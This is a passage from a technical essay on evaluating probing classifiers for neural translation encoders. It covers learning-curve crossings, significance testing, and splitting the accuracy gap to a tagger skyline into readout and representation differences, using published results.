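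Starting the task model from a pretrained network would help, and recent parsers such as the one in *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (2026) do this. But such a skyline has learned from text that may be new to both the probe and the original model, so the training data no longer match.

### Where the curves cross

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an example in which the number of labels determines which of two representations is better. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in certain positions, which the learner doesn't know, is even or odd. One representation is a single bit that matches the correct label except for random errors, and the other is the raw string. Suppose d is 100 and the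 single bit is wrong 10% of the time. A probe on that bit reaches 90% accuracy almost immediately and never improves. A learner that gets the raw strings and solves for the hidden positions does little better than guessing at first, but becomes perfect once it has seen 100 linearly independent strings, which takes slightly more than 100 examples. The raw-input learner is therefore a skyline for the probe at 200 examples but not at 50.

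Similar crossings occur with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from raw pixels, from the features of a network pretrained on photographs, and from the features of an autoencoder trained on the digits. The raw-pixel classifier corresponds to the task model.

| Input to the classifier | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed to reach a loss of 0.1 |
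|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Features pretrained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the raw-pixel classifier is the worst of the three and the autoencoder features are the best. With 31,936 labels, the autoencoder features are the worst. The features pretrained on photographs still beat raw pixels, so the raw-pixel classifier is not an upper bound for every probe, even with this many labels.

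The last column turns the gap on its side. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input of the full labelled set and taking its loss as a target, ε. For each representation, they then ask for the smallest number of labels n at which the probe's expected loss L(n) reaches the target:

min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

The target loss ε is 0.1, which is the raw-pixel classifier's loss with 31,936 labels. The features pretrained on photographs reach it with about a ninth as many. If a representation never reaches the target, the method shows only that it needs more labels than were available. Reporting that is more honest than ranking classifiers that all missed the target.

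The crossing point also varies between properties of the same data. *Unlocking Telemetry Potential* (2024) compares linear probes on frozen representations of heart recordings with models trained directly on the labels. For age and sex, the probes do better with 1% or 10% of the labels but worse with all of them. For the time intervals in the heartbeat, the directly trained models do better even with 1%. In image recognition, *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (2020) found that the advantage of pretraining most often shrinks as the number of labels increases, before the performance of the model trained from scratch levels off.

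Studies of translation encoders rarely show how both the probe's and the task model's accuracy change with the amount of labelled data. Zhang and Bowman varied the probe's labelled data but trained no task model on the smaller sets, so the gap between the probe and a skyline at each size is unknown. Belinkov notes more generally that few studies have carefully examined the effect of the probing dataset's size.

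The remedy is to train both the probe and the task model on training sets of different sizes, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labelled sentences, with several random samples at each size, and to plot both curves on the same axes. If the task model is still improving at the largest size, its score underestimates what direct training can achieve. Automatic labels can extend both curves with less manual labelling, though they may slow learning. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) found that label noise made a classifier of crop and weed images need disproportionately more training data to reach the same performance. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) proposes two numbers that can be reported when there is no room for a plot: the error at a stated training size, and the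 "data-reliance", which measures how much the error would change if that size changed.

### How much data a reliable gap requires

Even a well-trained skyline's accuracy can differ from a probe's by chance if the test set is small. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for pairs of probes in *On the data requirements of probing*. They measured power, the probability that a statistical test detects a real difference, and aimed for at least 0.8. When the task was predicting tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish a probe on BERT from a probe on averaged static word vectors, but 4,096 were enough.

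Their method uses McNemar's test, which would work equally well for a probe and a task model with the same test items. It ignores the items that both get right or both get wrong. If b is the number that only the task model gets right and c the number that only the probe gets right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Take 500 test items, a task model at 95% and a probe at 92%. If b is 20 and c is 5, the statistic is 9, and the three-point gap is clearly significant. If the two never make the same mistake, b is 40 and c is 25, the statistic is about 3.5, and the same gap is not significant. Readers who see only the two accuracies cannot distinguish these cases.

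Zhu and colleagues also estimate how many training examples a comparison needs. They run a small pilot, take the difference Δ between the two accuracies, and require each probe to be within Δ/2 of the best probe of its kind. A standard bound from learning theory then gives

n = 8 log(2|F| / δ) / Δ²,

where |F| is the number of different probes that the training could produce and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Half the gap requires four times the data, so small gaps between a probe and a skyline quickly become expensive to confirm.

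The absolute numbers are less reliable. For a linear probe with 769 weights, each of which can take 2³² values, the paper gives the number of possible probes as 2³² × 769, but the correct number is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. Correcting this would multiply the recommended training sizes by about 350. The recommendations are also unstable, because they depend on the square of a difference that a small pilot measures poorly. For the comparison between BERT and static vectors, they range from 158,315 to 4,600,037 training examples depending on the pilot, although 16,384 were enough in the experiments themselves.

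## Probing a tagger's hidden states: the 2020 comparison of translation and tagging encoders

The gap between a probe on a translation encoder and a task model has at least two causes. The encoders learned different tasks, and the task model predicts tags with a trained decoder, while the probe is a simple classifier. The comparison with Word2Tag does not separate these causes, because Belinkov and colleagues reported Word2Tag's own score but no score for a probe on its hidden states.

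For *On the Linguistic Representational Power*, whose journal version appeared in 2020, Belinkov and colleagues trained a tagger, froze it, and fitted the same kind of classifier to the vectors from its encoder and from a translation encoder. In all seven comparisons, the probe on the tagger's encoder scored higher than the translation probe and lower than the tagger itself, so its score divides the gap between the translation probe and the tagger into two parts.

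### How the tagger and the two probes work

The original models translate German, Czech, Russian and French into English, and English into German. Belinkov and colleagues trained them on about 2.5 million sentence pairs from news, TED talks and European Parliament proceedings. The encoders in this comparison are bidirectional and process a sentence one character at a time, with a marker between words. Characters gave the best morphological accuracy of the input units the study tried, as much as 14 points above whole words, so the comparison uses the most favourable kind of translation encoder.

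Tags apply to words, but these encoders compute a vector for every character. To get one vector per word, the researchers took the forward state at the word's last character and the backward state at its first. At those positions, each direction has processed the whole word and the context on its side. With 500 numbers per direction and four layers, a word's vector has 500 × 2 × 4 = 4,000 numbers. The probe is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the 4,000 numbers for each possible tag and predicts the tag with the highest sum.

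The labels came from automatic tools, such as TreeTagger for Russian and RDRPOSTagger for German, Czech and French. The probes were trained on 14,498 labelled sentences in German, English and Czech, 11,824 in Russian and 11,495 in French. The test sets had between 3,003 and 8,172 sentences.

The task model is a character-to-tag network. Belinkov and colleagues tagged the source side of the translation data with the automatic tools, then trained the network with the same regime as for translation, but with tags as the output. Given the letters of "Obama receives Netanyahu", the network should produce NP VBZ NP. It was trained on the entire corpus, roughly 170 to 220 times as many labelled sentences as the probes had.

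For the task-optimised probe, the researchers ran the probing sentences through this tagger's frozen encoder and trained another logistic regression on the resulting vectors, without using the tagger's decoder. Both probes are therefore linear, whereas the 2016 parsing study attached a new decoder to each frozen translation encoder.

The results are accuracies in per cent, and the floor is the per-word lookup table.

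| Property and language | Floor | Translation probe | Task-optimised probe | Task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, German | 88.4 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 98.3 |
| Part of speech, English | 90.1 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Part of speech, French | 92.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Morphology, German | 68.3 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| Morphology, Czech | 70.4 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 95.7 |
| Morphology, Russian | 74.8 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
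| Morphology, French | 84.7 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 98.6 |

These scores measure agreement with the automatic tools, and the training and test data may also overlap. The paper describes the sentences labelled for probing as a subset of the translation training data, but it isn't clear whether this includes the test sentences. If it does, the tagger had already trained on the test sentences with the same labels. That would inflate the scores of both the tagger and the task-optimised probe, which uses the tagger's encoder. The translation encoder would have seen these sentences too, but without their tags.

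### Splitting the gap

The total gap is the sum of two differences:

task model − translation probe = (task model − task-optimised probe) + (task-optimised probe − translation probe).

The first bracket is the readout difference, which compares two ways of getting tags from the same encoder's vectors. The second bracket is the representation difference, which compares two encoders using the same kind of probe and the same labelled sentences.

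For part of speech in German, the total gap is 98.3 − 94.0 = 4.3 points, of which 2.9 are readout difference and 1.4 are representation difference. A linear probe loses 2.9 points even on the vectors that the tagger's own decoder uses, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the translation encoder, as a reader who saw only the tagger's score might.

The paper doesn't report these splits. The last three columns below are calculations from its scores, and the tag counts are the paper's own.

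| Property and language | Number of tags | Total gap | Readout difference | Representation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, German | 54 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Part of speech, English | 42 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Part of speech, French | 33 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Morphology, German | 509 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Morphology, Czech | 1,004 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Morphology, Russian | 602 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
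| Morphology, French | 183 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

For English part-of-speech tagging, almost all of the gap comes from the difference in readout. A linear probe does about as well on an encoder trained to translate into German as on one trained on the tags of an entire translation corpus. For French, most of the gap comes from the representations, which account for 2.2 of the 2.9 points.

On average, the part-of-speech gaps consist of 1.8 points of readout difference and 1.3 points of representation difference, while the morphology gaps consist of 3.7 and 6.2 points, respectively. Training for the tags therefore helps a linear probe most with morphological detail. This is plausible because translating into English doesn't require some of this detail. The German "Hauptstadt" is feminine, but it would be translated as "capital" whatever its gender, so making gender easy to extract would do little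 to improve the translation.

The two parts always add up to the total, but a different experiment could divide the same total differently. The study uses two encoders (translation and tagging) and two ways to get tags from them (a trained decoder and a linear probe), but covers only three of the four combinations. It omits a tagging decoder trained on the frozen translation encoder. If that combination reached 97.5% on German part of speech, changing the encoder would lower accuracy by only 0.8 points with a decoder on both, and switching from that decoder to the linear probe would lower it by the other 3.5. The 1.4 points in the table are therefore the accuracy lost by using the translation encoder with a linear probe trained on about 14,500 labelled sentences, and a more powerful readout might show a smaller or larger loss.

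The Czech split is also uncertain because the paper gives three different scores for what looks like the same kind of probe. The score is 85.2% in the skyline comparison, 88.3% in a comparison of ways to combine character states (for the method described above), and 81.7% in an appendix, apparently for a translation system trained without the parliamentary proceedings. The Czech representation difference is 5.3 points with the first score, but it would be 2.2 with the second and 8.8 with the third. For Russian, the paper reports both 87.7% and 88.8%, and the higher score would reduce the difference from 2.8 points to 1.7. The paper doesn't explain these discrepancies. The German split is more certain, since the German score is 80.5% in both of the main comparisons.

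The readout differences don't depend on the translation probe, so none of this affects them.

### What the readout difference consists of

Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the tagger outperforms a probe on its own encoder either because the representations lack some of the available information or because a simple classifier can't extract all of it. The tagger's decoder has no access to the input text, only to the encoder's states and the tags it has already produced, so all its information about the sentence must come through those states. The encoder's states as a whole therefore can't lack information that the tagger uses. A single word's vector can, because the decoder might find the relevant information in the states for other characters or words.

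The linear classifier is one likely source of the lost accuracy. It adds up the contributions of the 4,000 numbers separately, so it can't use a number whose meaning depends on the value of another. The decoder's nonlinear layers don't have this restriction. Training the tagger therefore didn't require the encoder to make the tags linearly separable, because the decoder could distinguish them even if they weren't.

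A probe with a hidden layer would probably recover part of this loss. Belinkov and colleagues chose a linear probe because they wanted to compare representations rather than reach the best possible accuracy. They note that stronger classifiers may raise the scores but typically leave the relative quality of representations unchanged. If that holds here, a stronger probe would shrink the readout difference and preserve the ranking of the two encoders, but the size of the representation difference could change.

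The amount of labelled data is another source. A logistic regression for Czech morphology has 4,000 weights for each of 1,004 tags, about four million in total, and must learn them from 14,498 sentences. Many of the tags will be rare in so little text. The tagger also has to learn rare tags, but from a far larger corpus. A logistic regression for French part of speech needs only 132,000 weights for 33 tags.

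The scores fit this explanation well. In order of increasing tag count, the readout differences are 0.7, 1.7, 2.9, 2.8, 3.1, 3.7 and 5.2 points, rising at every step except for one drop of 0.1. The representation differences show no such trend. However, seven results from five languages can't establish a cause, and a larger tag set also makes the problem harder for a linear classifier, however much data it is trained on.

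The decoder and its attention mechanism also do some of the tagging, which a probe on the encoder does not measure. In the German phrase "in der Hauptstadt der USA", for example, the first "der" is dative, singular and feminine, and the second is genitive plural. Each article shares its case and number with the noun that follows. Once the decoder has tagged the first "der", it could use that tag as strong evidence that "Hauptstadt" is also dative, singular and feminine. The probe predicts the two tags independently, so it can combine a dative article with a genitive noun. Larger tag sets usually contain more of these agreement features, so this explanation also implies that the readout difference should grow with the number of tags.

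Attention can also collect information from every character of a word, while the probe sees only the states at the word's two ends. How much this matters depends on where a character-based encoder stores information about a word. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020), in *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, studied this in a system that translates Finnish into English. They trained probes with one hidden layer on the states of the encoder and compared several ways to turn the character states of a word into one vector. These are some of their accuracies on the first layer:

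| What the probe receives | Part of speech (%) | Number (%) | Grammatical case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | 73.81 | 71.90 | 57.94 |
| Average of all states | 93.29 | 75.10 | 60.40 |
| Output of an untrained LSTM run over all states | 92.57 | 95.32 | 92.25 |

The LSTM in the bottom row has random weights, which the researchers kept fixed while they trained the probe. It still raises accuracy on grammatical case by more than 30 points over either simpler method. Tang and colleagues conclude that information about a word is spread over all its characters.

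That conclusion seems right if "information" is meant broadly, but the jump doesn't prove that the encoder had computed the case. Finnish marks case with endings, and the character states might just preserve the letters of the ending in order. The untrained LSTM can combine these states into a vector that lets the probe identify the ending. Some of the study's other results are also odd. For example, the same probes reach only about 40% accuracy on part of speech with a subword encoder, and Tang and colleagues found no error in their setup that would explain the low score.

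The size of the loss in Finnish doesn't carry over to the 2020 taggers either. Tang and colleagues treated the separator after a word as its last character, whereas Belinkov and colleagues combined a forward state at one end of the word with a backward state at the other. Using these end states worked better than averaging over all characters, by 1.3 points for German morphology and 4.4 for Russian. The Finnish results still make it likely that a probe on a few selected states misses information that a decoder with attention can use.

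This loss may differ between the two encoders. If translation training spreads morphological information across the characters while tagging training concentrates it at the ends of the word, the choice of states lowers the translation probe's accuracy more. The extra loss would appear in the representation difference, although it comes from how the researchers built the vectors.

The published scores can't show how much each source contributes, but further experiments on the same tagger could. The simplest would be to train the linear probe on the whole translation corpus, which the tools had already labelled, instead of about 14,500 sentences. Any improvement would show how much accuracy the probe had lost by having few labels. A probe with hidden layers, trained on the same full corpus, would then show how much it had lost by being linear. The rest of the gap would come from the other characters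 and words that the decoder can attend to, and from the tags it has already produced.

### How much of the distance the translation probe covers

The raw gaps are hard to compare across the seven rows because the floors are very different. To account for this, we can measure the fraction of the distance from floor to skyline that a probe covers, using either the task model or the task-optimised probe as the skyline. These percentages are again calculated from the published 2020 scores.

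| Property and language | Translation probe (%) | Distance covered to the task model | Distance covered to the task-optimised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, German | 94.0 | 57% | 80% |
| Part of speech, English | 95.8 | 75% | 97% |
| Part of speech, French | 96.3 | 56% | 63% |
| Morphology, German | 80.5 | 50% | 57% |
| Morphology, Czech | 85.2 | 58% | 74% |
| Morphology, Russian | 87.7 | 66% | 82% |
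| Morphology, French | 88.2 | 25% | 32% |

On morphology, the French translation encoder has the highest raw score of the four languages but covers by far the smallest fraction of the distance from the lookup table to either skyline. Its probe scores only 3.5 points above the lookup table, while the task-optimised probe scores 11.1 above it. The Russian probe's raw score is half a point lower than the French, but it covers 66% and 82% of the distance to its two skylines because its lookup table scores ten points lower and its skylines are lower too.

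The choice of skyline matters most where the readout difference is large relative to the whole distance. On German part of speech, the translation probe covers 57% of the distance to the task model. The task-optimised probe, a linear probe on vectors trained for these tags, covers only (95.4 − 88.4) / (98.3 − 88.4), or 71%. With the task-optimised probe as the skyline, the translation probe therefore covers 80% of the distance. For German morphology the two skylines give much closer fractions, 50% and 57%, because most of the gap between the translation probe and the task model is representation difference.

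The fraction becomes unstable when the floor and the skyline are close together. A change of one point in the probe's accuracy moves the fraction by

1 / (skyline − floor).

For Czech morphology, where the floor and the task-optimised probe are 25.3 points apart, one point of accuracy changes the fraction by about 4 percentage points. For English part of speech, where the gap is only 5.9 points, it changes the fraction by 17. One more point of accuracy there would raise the fraction from 97% to 114%, although the translation probe would be only 0.8 points more accurate than the task-optimised one.

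When the floor and skyline are close, reporting the fraction of the distance a probe covers without the accuracies can make small differences look large. For the United Nations encoders of Belinkov and colleagues, the floor and the Word2Tag skyline are 3.6 points apart on part of speech. The best one-directional layer covers about 1% of that distance. The best bidirectional layer scores 1.3 points higher but covers 38%, and layer 0, which is below the floor, covers −113%. The fraction is undefined if the skyline equals the floor. If the skyline is below the floor, the sign flips and a better probe gets a lower value.

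If the scores are in doubt, the fraction is unreliable even when the distance is wide. If the paper's other Czech results replace 85.2%, the fraction of the distance covered to the task-optimised probe could be anywhere from 56% to 89%.

The floor also has to be demanding. If the floor were the accuracy from always guessing the most common tag, and that were 20% on French morphology, the translation probe would cover 87% of the distance to the task model instead of 25%, and nearly any probe would look close to the skyline. Fractions from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same kind of floor and the same kind of skyline. It is safest to print the fraction next to the three accuracies used to compute it.

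Belinkov and colleagues prefer the task-optimised probe to the task model as a reference, because the task model learned from far more labelled data and predicts tags with a much more sophisticated network than a logistic regression. They call the task-optimised probe "a much closer skyline reference" because it matches the translation probe in data and architecture. But they add that this is "still comparing apples to oranges", since one encoder's vectors were trained for tagging and the other's for translation.

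## What the gap between a tagging-trained and a translation-trained encoder can show

On German morphology, a linear probe scores 9.1 points higher on the tagger's vectors than on the translation encoder's. It is tempting to conclude that translation taught its encoder less morphology than the same network could have learned. That argument has four premises:

1. The tagging encoder shows the best that this architecture can do.
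2. The two encoders differ only in their training objective.
3. A linear probe works equally well on both encoders' vectors.
4. A lower score therefore means that translation taught the encoder less morphology.

Belinkov and colleagues don't make this argument, and they warn against it in their remark about apples and oranges. But they mention only that the two sets of vectors come from training for different tasks, which is just part of the problem.

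### The best this architecture can do

Training reduces the errors of the tagger's own decoder, and the researchers add the linear probe afterwards. Because nothing in that training maximises the probe's accuracy, the tagger probably doesn't show the highest probe accuracy the architecture allows.

Training an encoder directly on the probed task usually raises a probe's score, but it can also lower it. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes, continuing to train the pretrained weights on a labelled task. They then froze the original and fine-tuned versions and trained the same kind of probe, a small nonlinear network, on each. In one of the smaller models, fine-tuning on the semantic function of prepositions reduced the probe's accuracy on that same task from 86.26% to 85.08%. This was the only such case in their experiments.

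Training on more text can also help an encoder more than training on labels. Liu and colleagues trained copies of ELMo's network on the Penn Treebank, each for a different task, and probed them all on nine target tasks. With its layers combined, the copy trained for part of speech averaged 65.1. ELMo itself, which learned language modelling from 800 million words, averaged 78.9. The gap shows how much the amount of text can change the scores of a fixed architecture, but not that ELMo is the better encoder for part of speech alone, because an average over nine tasks favours a general-purpose encoder.

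The argument holds without this premise, however, because it requires only that one encoder of the same design yield higher probe accuracy, and the tagger does. If an even better encoder exists, the translation encoder is more than 9.1 points below the architecture's best.

### Labels that only the tagger's encoder learned from

The assumption that the encoders differ only in their objective has a more serious problem. The tagger's encoder learned from automatic labels for about 2.5 million sentences, while the translation encoder learned from no labels. Both probes were then trained on the same 14,498 labelled German sentences, but the much larger set of labels had already shaped the tagger's vectors. A rare morphological tag might occur only a few times in the probe's training set and hundreds of times in the tagger's.

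The best defense of comparing the two encoders is that a network can't be trained to tag without tags, and that the translation encoder had its own supervision, 2.5 million human translations that the tagger never received. This defense holds if the question is what happens when tags replace translations as the training signal, but not if the question is how well translation teaches morphology compared with other tasks that also provide no tags.

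One partial remedy is to train both linear probes on the labels of the whole corpus. Both encoder-probe pairs would then have been trained on the same labels, though only the tagger's encoder would have been trained on them. The representation difference would probably shrink, because a probe trained on many labels can make up for some of what an encoder hasn't learned. Among the encoders that Zhang and Bowman trained on five million sentences, the bidirectional language model led the best translation encoder by 0.6 points on part of speech and 0.4 on CCG supertags when the probes were trained on all the labels. With 1% of the labels, the leads grew to 1.1 and 1.8 points.

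Zhang and Bowman's design avoids the label problem because none of their encoders learned from tags. They trained LSTMs of similar size on the same English sentences for four objectives: translating into German, language modelling, reproducing the sentence, and generating a neighbouring sentence ("skip-thought"). The table gives the probes' accuracies for encoders trained on five million sentences. Each figure comes from the better of the two recurrent layers and, where they tried both, the better of the versions with and without attention.

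| Training objective | Part of speech, all labels (%) | Part of speech, 1% of labels (%) | CCG, all labels (%) | CCG, 1% of labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional language modelling | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 92.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| None (random weights) | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |

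The cleanest comparison in the table is between encoders trained to translate and encoders trained to reproduce the sentence, because they have the same architecture and source text and differ only in what the decoder has to produce. When both use attention, the translation encoder leads by 4.2 points on part of speech with all the labels and by 13.4 points with 1% of them. This is good evidence that training on translation, and not just exposure to English sentences, makes part of speech easier to predict.

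The lead of language modelling over translation is harder to interpret. Even when trained on only one million sentences, the language model scores 96.4% on part of speech and 92.5% on CCG, slightly above the translation encoder trained on five million. But Zhang and Bowman point out that a language model's training loss, like the tagging probe's, applies to every word. A language model also predicts the next word directly from its top state, with no decoder in between, so its training favours states from which a simple output layer can make predictions. Language modelling may therefore have produced vectors better suited to this probe without teaching the model more syntax.

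Belinkov and colleagues used a similar design with Arabic as the source language. They trained encoders only on the Arabic sentences that all their parallel corpora shared, either to translate them into English, German or Hebrew or to reproduce them. The probes predicted Arabic morphology best from the encoder that translated into English, then German, then Hebrew, and worst from the one that reproduced the Arabic. This ranking runs against the expectation that a target language with rich morphology teaches an encoder more morphology. However, the English system also translated best, so the ranking may reflect how well each network learned its task rather than what the task requires.

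These comparisons contain no tagger, so they can't replace a skyline. The Penn Treebank experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer. They trained ELMo's architecture on the same sentences either as a language model or for one of eleven labelled tasks, so the text and architecture were the same and only the labels differed. Language modelling had the best average over the nine target tasks, at 66.5, narrowly ahead of two of the labelled tasks at 66.1. For individual targets, though, training on a related labelled task often worked best. When the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two words in web text, for example, the best results came from training the encoder on the same task with the treebank's newspaper text. Direct supervision thus has an advantage even when both encoders learn from identical sentences, although a treebank is a very small corpus for a language model.

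### Vectors arranged for the probe

The third premise, that the linear probe works equally well on both encoders, does not account for how training shapes the vectors. Tagging errors change the tagger's encoder as well as its decoder, so the encoder's states move towards positions from which the rest of the network can tell the tags apart. The translation encoder is not trained to separate tags, and it has to preserve more information, since "Hauptstadt" (capital) and "Hauptstraße" (main street) can have the same morphological tag but need different translations. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) note that the ideal representation for a single task would be identical to the output of an accurate classifier. For tagging, that representation would contain only the tags, which are not enough for translation.

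How much this helps the task-optimised probe depends on what lies between the encoder and the predicted tags. If the tagger had a single output layer directly on the encoder, that layer would be a logistic regression, and training would push the encoder to make the tags linearly separable. The probe would then have to relearn little more than the discarded output layer. The 2020 taggers have an attention mechanism and a recurrent decoder in between, and the readout differences of 0.7 to 5.2 points suggest that these components do part of the tagging. The probe therefore gets only part of the advantage it would have with a single output layer, and the size of that part probably varies from one property to another.

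Zhou and Srikumar studied fine-tuning without a separate decoder. They examined the vectors with an algorithm that starts with every word as its own cluster and merges neighbouring clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with one that has a different label. If it ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the training data. In the smallest BERT model, the algorithm found 3,936 clusters for part of speech before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, close to the 17 tags. The accuracy of their nonlinear probe rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%. Fine-tuning greatly simplified the arrangement of the words, but the nonlinear probe could already classify most of them correctly. A linear probe would probably have gained more, and a researcher who used only that probe might have concluded that the model had learned more grammar.

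This effect may be smaller in the translation study, where the probes receive 4,000 numbers per word and a linear classifier has many more dimensions in which to separate the labels. The smallest BERT model has only 128 numbers per word, and most of the larger ones tested were linearly separable from the start.

*DIRECTPROBE* gives another example of representations that seem to need different classifiers. On part of speech, four pretrained models each gave 17 clusters, one per tag, while RoBERTa-large gave 1,487. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that a linear classifier is not the best choice for RoBERTa-large. But a linear classifier still fits 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training words, so the contrast is smaller than the cluster counts suggest. Three errors in 10,000 rule out perfect linear separability, but they could hardly explain a gap of several points between two encoders.

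The way a probe learns can matter as much as its size. Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept both the vectors and the number of trained weights fixed and varied only the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises. They used the final layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. Each of their two models learns a matrix B and computes the distance between words i and j from their vectors h as

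d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖.

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) adjusts B so that this distance approximates the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The alternative, a simple parser, finds the tree with the smallest total distance under the current B, compares it with the correct tree, and adjusts B to reduce the difference between their totals. The parser only has to place linked words nearer to each other than unlinked ones, whereas the structural probe has to get all the distances roughly right.

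The parser found more of the correct links in seven of the nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. On a second measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, the structural probe scored higher in all nine. Each model did best on the measure closest to its own training loss. When Maudslay and colleagues converted both models' distances into trees and recomputed the distances from those trees, the average difference on the second measure fell to 0.0006.

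Maudslay and colleagues conclude that, apart from limits on complexity, a probe should not differ in design from a model built for the same task. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) likewise calls probes and supervised models mathematically equivalent, but says that a supervised model is meant to predict well and a probe to identify information in the vectors. For the translation comparison, the 11.1 points are a warning that a gap between a probe and a task model can arise without any difference in the representation. The tagging probe also has a more specific advantage on the tagger's vectors, which already suit its loss because the probe and the tagger are trained to predict the same tags.

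A researcher can defend the linear probe on the grounds that ease of linear prediction is what they want to measure. The tagger's more convenient arrangement is then an advantage rather than a flaw in the comparison. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion must then be about what a linear probe can predict from the vectors, not how much morphology the encoder has learned.

### Missing or hard to extract

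Belinkov quotes two studies that interpret low probing accuracy differently. One takes it to suggest that the hidden state doesn't represent the information. The other adds the qualification that the information may be present but not in a useful form.

Fine-tuning can make distinctions harder to generalise to new sentences without erasing them. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base on part-of-speech tagging and then probed it for the semantic function of prepositions. Tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training on it favours moving their representations together. For all 40 function labels, the distance to the nearest other label shrank, and the probe's accuracy fell from 87.75% to 83.24%, yet the labels remained linearly separable in the data. A tagger's encoder may likewise be worse than a translation encoder for properties that the tags ignore, and a comparison on tags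 alone would not reveal this.

Liu and colleagues designed a test to distinguish between information missing from a word's vector and a probe too simple to extract it. They kept ELMo frozen and replaced the linear probe with each of two larger probes, which had nearly equal numbers of weights. One was a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, which still received one word's vector at a time. The other had a small LSTM, which could combine the vectors of several words. If both improve on the linear probe by about the same amount, the linear probe was probably too simple. If the LSTM improves on it much more, the information was probably missing from the word's own vector and the LSTM had to assemble it from the context.

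Detecting grammatical errors fits the first pattern, because both larger probes scored at least 18 points above the linear one and within 1.5 points of each other. Predicting the type of phrase three levels above a word fits the second, at least in part, because the hidden layer added 11 points and the LSTM 17. Liu and colleagues infer that ELMo doesn't capture the information this task needs. It would be safer to conclude that the information isn't in this word's vector, because the LSTM worked only from ELMo's vectors, so whatever it used was somewhere in them.

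A researcher could run the same test on the translation encoder by freezing it and training both kinds of larger probe on its states, with the full set of automatic labels. If a probe with a hidden layer closed most of the gap to the tagger on German morphology, the information was in each word's own state, but in a form the original probe could not fully use. If only the LSTM closed the gap, the information was spread over several positions. If neither did, there would be much stronger evidence that the encoder lacked the information.

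Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, took a different approach and compared a language model with taggers directly, without relying on a probe's accuracy. They ran the same text through both networks and measured the similarity of the resulting vectors with a method from *SVCCA* (2017). The method first reduces each network's vectors to the directions that account for 99% of their variance. It then looks for a weighted sum of one network's numbers and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible, then for the next such pair, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations ρ_i,

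ρ̄ = (1 / min(m₁, m₂)) Σ ρ_i,

where m₁ and m₂ are the sizes of the two layers. Because the method searches for the best weighted sums, two networks can get a high score even if they store the same content in different coordinates.

The score could in theory reach 1, but two language models that differed only in their random starting weights scored about 0.64, which Saphra and Lopez used as an upper reference. To set a floor, they trained additional taggers on randomly shuffled tags. They followed a language model through 50 passes over 227 million words of Wikipedia. Its recurrent layers became more similar to those of the taggers, although similarity in the first layer initially fell. Its word embeddings became less similar to the taggers' embeddings. The recurrent layers most resembled those of a tagger for coarse parts of speech. The similarity to a tagger that predicted the article's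 topic stayed below the floor.

Ordinary probes had shown almost no change over the same period, although the language model was improving. Saphra and Lopez conclude that probes are too insensitive to follow learning over time. This may be too harsh, because they first measured after a full pass through the training text, when the tags may already have been easy to predict.

Saphra and Lopez reason that a language model that encodes a category must resemble a model trained to predict that category. But two networks can both encode part of speech and differ in nearly everything else, and the average correlation also reflects those other differences. This could explain the odd result for topics, which Saphra and Lopez suggest arose because the language model had discarded the context needed to identify a topic. The tagger trained on real topics may instead have discarded details about individual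 words, while the one trained on shuffled topics had to memorise them, which would make the shuffled-topic tagger more like a language model. The choice of tagger also matters, since the similarity for coarse parts of speech dropped sharply when the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one.

Measuring what translation taught an encoder requires comparing the encoder before and after translation training, not comparing it with a tagger. The encoder can learn a great deal from translation and still score well below a tagger. Belinkov and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after comparison in their study of grammatical relations between words. Probes on the trained translation encoders improved with each layer, while probes on untrained encoders got worse after the first layer.

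### What the gap does support

Two claims hold despite these objections. The first is that a linear probe using about 14,500 labelled sentences predicts German morphology better from the tagger's vectors than from the translation encoder's. This is useful to anyone choosing between the two sets of vectors for that purpose, whatever the reason one is better.

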